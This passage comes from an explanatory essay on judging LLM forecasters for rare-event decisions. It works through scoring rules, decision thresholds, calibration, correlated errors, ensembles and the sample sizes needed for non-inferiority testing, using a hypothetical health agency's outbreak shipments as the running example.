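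### What the Brier score averages

The Brier score is still useful because it averages the costs of forecast errors over every possible threshold. Suppose many users face the same event and the same loss, L = 1, but their thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user's regret is how much more they spend or lose than they would have with perfect foresight. A user who acts before a non-event has a regret of t, the cost of the precaution. A user who fails to act before an event has a regret of 1 − t, the loss minus the cost of preventing it.

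If the forecast is p and the event happens, the users with thresholds above p have failed to act. Their regret, averaged over all users, is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2.

If the event does not happen, the users with thresholds below p have acted for nothing, and the average regret is

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2.

Both results are half the squared error, so the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score. District B in the first table has a squared error of 0.49, so its average regret is 0.245.

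*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics to Shuford and colleagues (1966) and credits *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) with interpreting it as an average over decisions. Schervish's method covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions. Flores and colleagues and *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) equate average regret with the whole Brier score. With the costs used here, average regret is half the Brier score, but this doesn't change how forecasters rank.

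This average suits a public leaderboard, whose organisers do not know who will use the forecasts or for what, but it can mislead someone with one decision to make. It gives half its weight to thresholds above 50%, which apply only to people whose precaution costs more than half the loss it prevents. It gives only 13% of its weight to thresholds below 13%, although the agency and all the users on Richardson's list have thresholds in that range.

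Palmer and Richardson credit Allan Murphy with proving in 1966 that the Brier skill score, measured against the base rate, equals the overall relative value for users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios. In Richardson's example, forecasts of heavy rain with a base rate of 2% had a Brier skill score of only 0.06. Their average value across all cost-loss ratios was therefore low, but users with low ratios could obtain up to about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

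The log score averages regret over the same range, but Flores and colleagues show that it weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)). The weight is about 51 at a threshold of 2% and 4 at 50%. This extra weight on low thresholds supports Metaculus' preference for log scores when rare events have large consequences. The log score is probably a better guide for the agency than the Brier score, but it still includes many thresholds irrelevant to outbreak supplies.

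### Net benefit

Medical researchers call the same idea net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced their version in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which uses the risk at which a patient would choose treatment to infer how the patient weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed disease. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

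In the notation used for the agency, the formula is

Net benefit = sH − (1 − s)F × t/(1 − t).

The first term is the share of all cases that are hits. The second is the share that are false alarms, multiplied by an exchange rate that converts them into hits. For the agency, the exchange rate is 1/49 and the net benefit is about 0.0060. The forecasts are therefore as useful as a system that sent supplies to six outbreaks in every 1,000 forecasts and never wasted a shipment. Supplying an outbreak saves 49 units, and 49 times the unrounded net benefit is 0.293, which is the saving per forecast over never shipping. The cost-loss model and net benefit therefore always rank two forecasters the same way for a given decision.

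The Brier score often differs from both. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) compare two hypothetical tests for a condition that affects 20% of patients, is fatal if missed, and is easy to treat. One test detects 95% of cases but gives a positive result for half the healthy patients. The other detects 50% of cases and gives a positive result for 5% of the healthy patients.

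| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, false alarms 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Detects 50%, false alarms 5% | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

These Brier scores treat a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%. The second test scores far better because most patients are healthy and it rarely gives a false positive. But at a threshold of 5%, it has a lower net benefit than treating everyone, which has a net benefit of 0.158. The two tests are equally useful at a threshold of 20%, and the second is better above that.

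Assel and colleagues find the same problem with poorly calibrated models. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold. When missing an event is worse than a false alarm, forecasts that are too high may be safer than ones that are too low, even if they are less accurate on average.

### When people disagree about the loss

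Nobody knows the true cost of an outbreak. Officials at the agency might estimate it at anywhere from 25 to 100 units, which would put the threshold between 4% and 1%. They would still agree on what to do about any forecast outside that range, so if most districts' forecasts are below 1% or well above 4%, the agency can use the forecasts without agreeing on the cost.

Vickers and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest net benefit across the range of thresholds that reasonable people hold. They also point out that using a model to make decisions requires some threshold. If nobody could say whether a 40% risk of cancer was high or low, a model that produced that figure could not help anyone decide whether to do a biopsy.

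One model may be best at the bottom of the disputed range and another at the top. Flores and colleagues propose averaging regret over that range only. To calculate this, an analyst raises every forecast below the range to its lower end and lowers every forecast above it to its upper end, then compares the squared errors with those of perfect forecasts adjusted in the same way.

One test of the method used models of breast cancer risk, where experts have put the risk that justifies preventive treatment with the drug tamoxifen at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a much worse Brier score than the standard version, 0.0415 against 0.0263. But its average regret was about 18% lower across the disputed range of thresholds, so someone choosing by Brier score would have picked the wrong model for this treatment.

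Averaging over a range of thresholds does not determine whose losses should count. A finance ministry that pays for the shipments may use a much higher threshold than a family living in the district would. Officials can use the forecasts to estimate the wasted supplies and missed outbreaks at each threshold, but choosing a threshold is a political decision.

### Risk aversion, limited stocks and ruin

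The cost-loss rule minimises average expense, which may be the wrong aim for someone who could not survive one large loss. Richardson therefore replaces money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each result is for the user. An official would imagine choosing between paying for a shipment and accepting some probability of an outbreak for which the agency is unprepared. The threshold is the probability at which the official finds the two equally attractive. A risk-averse official might choose 1%, although the costs in the agency's accounts imply 2%. The ratio of utilities then replaces C/L, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

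How risk-averse the agency should be depends partly on whether outbreaks occur independently. If they do, unusually high and low losses will roughly cancel out across hundreds of districts, and average expense is a reasonable guide. But diseases spread between neighbouring districts, so several large losses may occur in the same month and exhaust the budget.

If the agency has supplies for only 20 districts, sending them to one means withholding them from another, so a fixed threshold of 2% no longer determines what it should do. Flores and colleagues distinguish such decisions from independent ones. If the potential loss is the same everywhere, the agency should choose the 20 districts with the highest risks. Only the ranking matters, so a forecaster that doubled every probability would lead to the same choice.

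When the possible loss is very large, forecasts must miss very few disasters to be worth using. Suppose an unprepared outbreak cost 1,000 units instead of 50. The threshold would fall to 0.1%, below the base rate, so without forecasts the agency should always ship. If it relied on forecasts with the earlier hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, its average cost would be about 2.1 units per decision, twice the cost of always shipping. At that false-alarm rate, forecasts would have to catch more than 91% of outbreaks to be worth using. If the loss were 100,000 units, they would have to catch more than 99.9%. Few organisations have seen enough disasters to establish that a forecaster is this reliable.

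At such stakes, many forecasts also cannot go low enough to be useful. Metaculus does not accept forecasts below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions. A user who acts on any risk above 0.01% would have to act on every such forecast, so the forecasts could not change the decision.

Minimising average cost also assumes that the organisation survives to make the next decision. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has only a 37% chance of surviving them all, and no earlier savings can make up for ruin. An organisation may therefore do better to cap its total probability of ruin than to minimise average cost. An LLM forecast could still justify extra precautions, but it would be a weak basis for removing existing ones, since that requires confidence that a very small probability is correct.

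### Forecasts that change what they predict

The calculations so far assume that supplies reduce the harm of an outbreak but do not affect whether one occurs. If the shipment contains vaccines, it may prevent the outbreak. The agency then needs two probabilities, p₀ for an outbreak without a shipment and p₁ for one with it. It should ship when

(p₀ − p₁)L > C.

Suppose the outbreak risk in a group of districts is 5% without vaccines, and a shipment prevents two-thirds of outbreaks. The agency should ship, because a shipment costs 1 unit and averts an average loss of 1.67 units. If it later checks the forecasts against what happened, it will find that only about 1.7% of the districts forecast at 5% had outbreaks. The forecaster will look badly calibrated even though its forecasts were correct, because the agency acted on them and prevented the other outbreaks.

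If an analyst corrected this apparent error by recalibrating the forecasts to 1.7%, these districts would fall below the 2% threshold and the agency would stop shipping vaccines to them. The risk would return to 5%, and the average expense would rise from 1.83 units per district to 2.5. To avoid this, the agency has to ask for the probability of an outbreak if it does nothing, and score the forecasts only in districts where it did nothing. But those districts mostly had low forecasts, so their outcomes provide little evidence about the accuracy of high ones. Randomly assigning shipments among districts close to the threshold would provide better evidence, but would mean withholding vaccines from some of them.

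This rule requires conditional forecasts, and experts told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems were worse at these than top superforecasters. A system that matches superforecasters on ordinary questions may therefore be less reliable for decisions about prevention.

Repeated false alarms can also make people respond less to later warnings. If district staff stop unpacking supplies promptly after several wasted shipments, the next shipment will avert less harm. If the averted loss fell from 50 units to 40, the threshold would rise from 2% to 2.5%. The agency may do better to set its threshold above C/L from the start and miss a few more outbreaks, so that people keep taking its warnings seriously.

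Publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose a published forecast gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors ignore it, and the bank's chance of failing is 5%. If the published figure were 95%, depositors would rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure would be 95%. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with the same expected Brier score of 0.0475. But the second would make failure 19 times as likely, so the publisher must consider the effects of publication as well as accuracy.

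## Which errors does a good average score hide?

A good average score can hide poor forecasts on one subject, or small errors near the probability at which a decision changes. A health agency that picks the LLM forecaster with the best overall score may still get bad outbreak forecasts. Software can reduce some of these errors without a person's help, but the usual corrections can do harm when the event is rare.

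### Uneven skill across subjects

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models could not search for evidence, so a full forecasting system would probably score better. The table gives Brier scores for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor Opus 4.6, on questions that resolved after June 2025. It leaves out two categories that had only 14 questions each.

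| Category | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| All | about 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.192 |

The two models' overall scores differ by only 0.009, but on geopolitics the newer model, Opus 4.6, has more than twice the error of the other. Both answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain this. The sample of 34 questions is too small to show that Opus 4.6 is generally worse at geopolitics, but the result does show that a single subject may have little effect on an average. A user who cared only about geopolitics would have learned almost nothing from the overall scores. The agency would learn even less,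 because the study has no health category.

Giving a model more information can also help on one subject and hurt on another. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 questions about events in 2025, first without evidence and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question was written. This table shows the four models' average share of correct yes-or-no answers.

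| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

The overall figure barely moved, although finance gained 12 points and entertainment lost 14. Each category has only 25 questions, so some of these changes may be luck. At least two of the study's Brier scores can't be right. The study reports that GPT-4.1, without news, answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.40. But a forecaster on the right side of 50% for 88% of the questions can't score worse than 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The models may sometimes have reported their confidence in their answer, which the scoring then treated as the probability of yes.

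The models' written reasoning shows how news misled them. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model correctly predicted no, because the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and few trading days remained. When given headlines about record highs, it put the probability of yes at 54%. Karkar and Chopra call this error recency bias.

They also found that models gave too much weight to rumours. A model that had correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June changed its answer after reading that such tariffs were "likely", although the question required them to be in force. In a third case, a model mistook the meaning of a term. The question asked about applications to MATS, an academic programme, but most of the news was about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about that instead.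 An outbreak forecaster faces similar risks, since early reports are often unconfirmed and officials may change the definition of a case.

Skill also varies with the form of the question. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that its team of bots trailed the Pro Forecasters by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions and by 32.9 on multiple-choice ones. These gaps mean that the probability the bots gave the actual outcome was about 14% lower than the Pros' on yes-or-no questions and about 28% lower on multiple-choice ones.

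A good average score may reflect other people's skill. This can happen on ForecastBench, where forecasters see the market price. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that even when a test doesn't supply a price or crowd forecast, a system with web search can find one and copy it. The paper recommends measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

### Calibration that fails near 0% and 100%

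A forecaster can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about unlikely events. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of four agents, LLMs that can run their own searches. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. They used 1,417 questions written in October 2025 and resolved by that December, and let the agents search only a copy of the web saved when the questions were written. In the table, calibration error and discrimination are the first two terms of Allan Murphy's decomposition.

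| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The Grok agent had the best calibration but the worst accuracy, because it was the weakest at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't (discrimination). Its stated probabilities typically differed from observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for Gemini (the square root of each agent's calibration error). Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus without search had the same calibration error as Gemini, 0.012, on questions resolved after June 2025.

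These typical gaps are several times larger than the agency's 2% threshold. But they are averages over all probabilities, so the gap near 2% could be larger or smaller. If a tenth of a system's forecasts gave 1% where the true risk was 5%, the calibration error would rise by only 0.00016, even though each of those mistakes would raise the agency's expected loss by 1.5 units.

Researchers disagree on whether LLMs are too cautious or too confident. Alur and colleagues found that LLM forecasts were too close to 50%. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi in which leading models were systematically overconfident. One developer quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* (2026) blamed a poor season on switching to Opus 4.6, which "turned out to be overconfident". But in tests by Liptay and colleagues, the same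 model was better calibrated than Gemini or GPT-5.4. The instructions, search tools and questions all differed, so a user has to measure the whole system's calibration on the relevant questions rather than infer it from the model's name.

Overconfidence is especially costly under the log score. Suppose two forecasters cover 100 districts, one of which has an outbreak. The cautious forecaster gives every district a 1% chance and the bold one gives 0.1%. Their total log scores are

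99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.6

and

99 × ln 0.999 + ln 0.001 = −7.0.

The bold forecaster scored better than the cautious one in 99 districts, but by only 0.009 each, and scored worse by 2.3 in the one it missed. It would have needed about 254 successes to make up for that miss. Their average Brier scores barely differ, and both round to 0.010. But for a user with a 0.5% threshold, the cautious forecast would have led to a shipment to the affected district, and the bold one would not.

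### Misjudging people and institutions

Some confident errors come from poor judgement about what people will do. Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to examine 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts, which either had the largest errors or fell furthest behind those of a more accurate system built by FutureSearch. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24. Most of the others were reasonable forecasts that turned out badly, as some will when events given a 20% chance happen one time in five.

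Most of the errors about the wider world concerned the incentives of political and business leaders, or whether leaders would do what they had announced. In October 2025, a Nigerian university lecturers' union began a two-week warning strike and said an indefinite strike would follow. The question was whether the union would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of the year. The Opus agent gave 72%, and 75% on a second run, relying heavily on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". FutureSearch's better system gave 30%. It took into account that negotiators had made progress on five of seven demands, and that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike and signed an agreement in December.

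The agent's other errors were more technical. It sometimes wrongly lowered its probability for a mild outcome after showing that a more extreme one was unlikely. Sometimes it made a good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one. It also relied on base rates after something had disrupted the process that produced them. A health agency should worry most about this last error, because a flood or a new strain can make a district's past outbreak rate misleading just when the forecast matters most.

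### Questions with a thin record

The good public scores come mostly from questions that resolve within weeks or months. Liptay and colleagues' questions resolved in under three months, and those in Metaculus' Spring 2026 tournament within about five. Astral Codex Ten points out that researchers don't want to wait 50 years for a result, and cites only one study of 25-year forecasts, which tested human forecasters. These scores are therefore relevant to the agency's monthly shipments, but provide little evidence about the forecasts behind a plan to build warehouses for the next two decades.

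There is also little evidence on conditional questions, which ask how likely an event is if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions, about a year before the post, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and were working on a new benchmark, but would not guess whether current systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

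Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question, such as whether vaccines prevent outbreaks. Suppose the agency has been sending vaccines to districts with a 5% risk of an outbreak, which cuts their risk to 1.7%. The districts it leaves out have a 0.5% risk. An LLM that has learned these patterns would correctly forecast a 1.7% chance of an outbreak if a district receives vaccines and 0.5% if it does not. If the agency read the difference as the effect of a shipment, it would conclude that vaccines more than triple the risk and stop shipping them, even though each shipment was saving more than it cost.

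A forecaster can reduce this problem by also conditioning on whatever made officials choose those districts. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which would be laborious for a person to forecast but takes little work with an LLM. At least one company does something similar, although Astral Codex Ten reports no known study of how well it works. The method is hard to test because nobody can observe the same district both with and without a shipment. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing. A system that fails in the game probably shouldn't guide vaccine shipments, but success would be only preliminary evidence about real districts.

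According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among the failures.

One such miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. A run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, but it may reflect a single mistake, since these questions all depend on how fast AI improves. Some experts therefore expect the forecasts to do better in future. Others suspect the problem is the standard method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, which works badly when the rate is changing fast. Telling an LLM to assume faster progress apparently doesn't fix this. Experts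 at the institute said the LLM just raises every AI-related probability without working out the implications.

### Plain faults

Many of the largest errors are technical mistakes rather than errors of judgement. Metaculus (2026) describes a bot that lost 80 peer-score points on one question because of a units error. Another developer's bot lost 90 points because it lacked an instruction to assume that the event in the question had not happened yet. The winner of the Spring 2026 tournament gained an average of 19 points per question, so a 90-point loss would have cancelled the winner's average gain from nearly five questions. Developers also repeatedly report bots that treat an open question as settled and submit a near-certain forecast.

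Other faults leave no obvious sign. One developer in Metaculus' collection of advice added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, and every later forecast that day silently became 50%. If this happened to the health agency's forecasts, the agency would ship to every district, which would cost nearly five times as much as using the real forecasts.

An agent may also forecast from missing or invented evidence. Telling the Future notes that agents can't always open pages that people can read, particularly those that use JavaScript. If a health ministry published its case reports on such a page, an agent that couldn't find them might mistake their absence for good news. LLMs also hallucinate, or present false information as fact. Metaculus lists this among the likely causes of extreme errors but doesn't estimate how often it happens. Xu and colleagues warn that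 an agent's explanation can be coherent without supporting its conclusion. This is hard to detect in forecasting because nobody yet knows the right answer.

Rare faults of this kind will not show up on a leaderboard. If one forecast in 1,000 is completely wrong because of such a fault, the average Brier score rises by at most 0.001.

### Errors that models share

Forecast errors do more damage when many happen at once. Ten missed outbreaks affect an average score equally whether they occur in one month or over several years, but a health agency might be able to cope with them only if they are spread out.

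Li and colleagues measured how much models tend to make large errors on the same questions. Across pairs of their six models, the average correlation between squared errors was 0.42 for questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 for those resolved after June 2025. Among the four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The models' errors were therefore least independent on recent events, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

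This limits what a user can gain by averaging forecasts. Suppose k forecasters each have a Brier score of B, their errors average zero, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The Brier score of their average forecast is then

B × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The score can't fall below ρB, however many forecasters the user adds. Liptay and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four agent runs, two using Opus 4.6 and one each using Gemini and GPT-5.4. The runs had a mean Brier score of 0.138, and their average forecast scored 0.125. By the formula, ρ was about 0.87, so adding more equally similar runs would not have brought the score below about 0.12.

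Part of the correlation between forecasters' errors is unavoidable. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both have the same large error. But similar systems also share real mistakes. One bot maker reported that all of the bot's supposedly independent forecasts on a question made the same "very silly assumption" about its resolution criteria.

Shared mistakes matter even more when many organisations use the same model. Suppose an outbreak threatens ten countries, and each country's health agency uses a forecaster with a hit rate of 0.8. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the outbreak is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same forecast, the chance is 20%. Each agency has the same average score in both cases, but when a shared forecast misses the outbreak, no neighbour has supplies ready to lend. Metaculus lists the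 effects of society relying on a couple of AI companies for its forecasts as an open research question.

### Recalibration

A user can correct some errors statistically, without anyone reviewing individual forecasts. The usual method, Platt scaling, replaces each forecast p with p′, where

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). An analyst chooses a and b to fit past forecasts to their outcomes. A positive a raises every probability. A b above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which corrects excessive caution, and a b between 0 and 1 pulls them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence.

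Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' forecasts this way lowered their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on yes-or-no questions is larger than the gap between the best two agents in Liptay and colleagues' test. But recalibration can remove only calibration error, and their Opus 4.6 agent had a calibration error of just 0.005. Well-calibrated systems will therefore benefit much less than Metaculus' bots did.

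The correction can also make forecasts worse. Several bot makers tried pushing forecasts towards the extremes but stopped because it seemed to do harm. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best spring 2026 survey* (2026) found a correlation of −0.30 between using this technique and tournament scores. The survey tested 33 features on only about 40 bots, so the result could easily be chance. Better developers may also have preferred other methods.

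For rare events, the main danger is a correction fitted mostly to forecasts in the middle of the range. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 60% rises only to 65%, but a forecast of 5% falls to 1.2%, which moves a district from well above the agency's threshold to below it. The agency would then ship only where the original forecast exceeded about 7%. The correction would be right if outbreaks followed the 5% forecasts only 1.2% of the time, but a user can't learn that from questions where most forecasts were between 20% and 80%.

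### Ensembles

Averaging several forecasts into an ensemble reduces the errors they don't share. In Liptay and colleagues' test, the average of four runs scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single run. In Metaculus' Spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 against the Pros, better than the best bot alone. Larger teams did worse because each added bot was weaker than the last.

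Weaker models can match a stronger one when their forecasts are combined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used ForecastBench data to compare the strongest model in each of 16 groups with pairs of weaker ones, weighting the forecasts in each pair by the models' past performance. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. However, each group had about 70 pairs, and a user would have to choose the right one in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help, and the gains varied by subject.

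An ensemble can't fix an error that all its members make. Liptay and colleagues ran their Opus agent eight times on 200 questions that another model had found difficult. On 45% of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, so their average was too. Some of these forecasts were probably reasonable even though the events went the other way, but running the same agent more times would not have helped with the rest.

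Averaging can also hide a warning that appears in only one run. Suppose nine runs give a district a 0.5% chance of an outbreak, while the tenth finds a worrying laboratory report and gives 10%. The mean is 1.45% and the median is 0.5%, both below the agency's threshold. If the report is genuine, the agency would have done better to follow the tenth run.

### Caps on extreme forecasts

Some developers limit how confident a forecast can be, for example by raising anything below 5% to 5% and lowering anything above 95% to 95%. This limits how much any one mistake can lower the log score. A wrong forecast of 99.9% scores −6.9 without the cap and −3.0 with it. A correct forecast of 99.9% scores only about 0.05 lower with the cap.

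Metaculus has found mixed evidence that caps help. In its Fall 2025 survey, 47% of the top 15 prize-winning bots used caps, compared with 29% of the lower half of winners, and the correlation between using caps and score was 0.48. In its Spring 2026 survey, the correlation was −0.03 among 41 bots. Caps may have helped more when bots made more gross errors, or the earlier result may have been partly luck.

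A cap can make forecasts useless for decisions about rare events. With a minimum forecast of 5%, every district would be above the agency's 2% threshold every month, so the agency would ship everywhere and its expense would rise from 0.207 to 1 unit per decision. The Brier score would barely worsen, since raising a correct forecast of 0.1% to 5% adds only 0.0024.

A lower minimum, such as 0.5%, would avoid this but would not protect the agency either. If a fault produced a forecast of 0.01% for a district in real danger, the minimum would raise it to 0.5%, and the agency would still not ship. A minimum changes the agency's decisions only if it is above the threshold for shipping, and then the agency would ship to every district regardless of the forecasts. A minimum below the threshold can therefore protect a bot's tournament score without preventing any missed outbreaks.

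## How much evidence shows that a model meets a threshold?

A health agency might require its LLM forecaster to be almost as accurate as its analysts, or to catch at least 80% of outbreaks. Under plausible assumptions, showing that it is almost as accurate takes more than a thousand questions. Measuring the share of outbreaks it catches could take 13 years. Most faster methods can make a poor forecaster look good.

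### Testing whether a model is good enough

The claim that AI has reached parity on ForecastBench rests on tests that found no statistically significant difference. Such a result may mean that two forecasters are equally accurate, or only that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. Suppose the agency compares its model with its analysts on 100 questions, and the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. If the model's true Brier score were 0.02 worse, a conventional test would still find no significant difference about 73% of the time. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned medical researchers against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference, and Alderson (2004) repeated the warning in an editorial with the same title.

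Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is about as good as an existing one. They choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for benefits such as lower cost. According to *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a review of trial records, they must justify the margin and fix it while planning the trial. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that an ordinary test starts by assuming the treatments are equally effective, so weak data cannot rule that out. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, so weak data are not enough to show that it is acceptable.

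To apply the test to forecasts, take the model's squared error on each question and subtract the analysts' squared error. Let d be the average difference over n questions, σ the standard deviation of the differences and M the margin. The model passes if

d + 1.645σ/√n < M.

The left-hand side is the upper end of a two-sided 90% confidence interval, the method that *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* takes from the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials. A model whose true shortfall equals the margin has only a 5% chance of passing. If the model and the analysts are equally accurate, the number of questions that gives the model an 80% chance of passing is

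n = ((1.645 + 0.842)σ/M)².

With a margin of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, that is about 1,390 questions.

| Margin | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,470 | 5,560 | 9,890 |
| 0.01 | 620 | 1,390 | 2,470 |
| 0.02 | 155 | 350 | 620 |

The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 is reasonable, because the confidence intervals that Liptay and colleagues report for pairs of AI forecasters imply values between about 0.08 and 0.20. The assumption that the model is as accurate as the analysts matters more. A model that was really 0.005 worse would still be within the margin, but would need about 5,560 questions to have the same chance of passing.

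Both forecasters should answer the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions and reported a standard error of 0.0097 for the best model's Brier score. If the agency compared two forecasters with similarly variable scores on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 3,900 questions. Lu's human experts had answered only 157 of the 334 questions, which was enough to find that the models were significantly worse than the experts, but too few to establish near-equality. With a standard deviation of 0.15, an equally good model would have an 80% chance of passing on 157 questions only if the margin were at least 0.03.

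Even a margin of 0.01 would be too wide for the agency's outbreak forecasts. The constant 1% forecast described earlier has a Brier score of 0.0099, so it would count as non-inferior to perfect foresight, which scores 0. The telemedicine review describes this kind of failure as a lack of assay sensitivity, meaning that a study cannot detect a real difference.

The agency could test expected expense instead. Missing an outbreak costs 49 units more than catching it. Suppose the model and the analysts both catch 80% of outbreaks, but disagree about 20% of outbreaks and 10% of outbreak-free cases. The standard deviation of the difference in expense between the model and the analysts is then about 2.2 units. With a margin of 0.05 units per decision, the agency would need about 12,100 forecasts for the test. An agency that covers 40 districts and forecasts monthly would take 25 years to make that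 many.

### Questions that move together

These calculations assume independent questions, but an outbreak in one district raises the risk next door. If questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In a year, the agency makes 480 forecasts, in 12 monthly groups of 40. With a correlation of 0.05 within each month, they are worth about 163 independent forecasts. Adding districts would help only up to a point, since a year's forecasts could never be worth more than 240 (12/0.05).

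Benchmarks have the same problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used 1,344 ForecastBench dataset questions, but this total counts a question more than once if it has several resolution dates.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains that a forecaster can also exploit the correlation. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and 1,000 other events each have a 90% chance of happening if the left wins and a 10% chance if the right wins. An honest forecaster gives each event 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes the left will win gives each event 90%, and scores about 0.09 if the left wins and 0.73 if the right wins. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. When that happens, an analyst who treated the 1,000 questions as independent would find overwhelming evidence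 that the gambler is the better forecaster. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the result.

### Rare events

Suppose the agency's forecaster has caught all n outbreaks so far. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper bound on the miss rate with 95% confidence.

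Yuan and colleagues used this calculation to check an LLM that had approved groups of logically related questions. They reviewed 50 groups of each of three types and found no errors, so the upper bound on the error rate was 5.82% for each type. Pooling all 150 groups lowered the bound to 1.98%.

For the agency, n is the number of outbreaks, not the number of forecasts. With a base rate of 1%, 40 districts average 4.8 outbreaks a year. If the forecaster misses none of the first ten outbreaks, which would take about two years, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the agency would need 59 outbreaks without a miss, which would take about 12 years. A single miss would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n.

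When the stakes are highest, an agency can't observe enough outcomes to prove that a model meets the threshold. In the earlier example where an unprepared outbreak caused a loss of 100,000 units, forecasts had to catch more than 99.9% of outbreaks to be worth using. To prove that a model does this, the agency would have to see it catch nearly 3,000 outbreaks without a miss, which would take more than 600 years.

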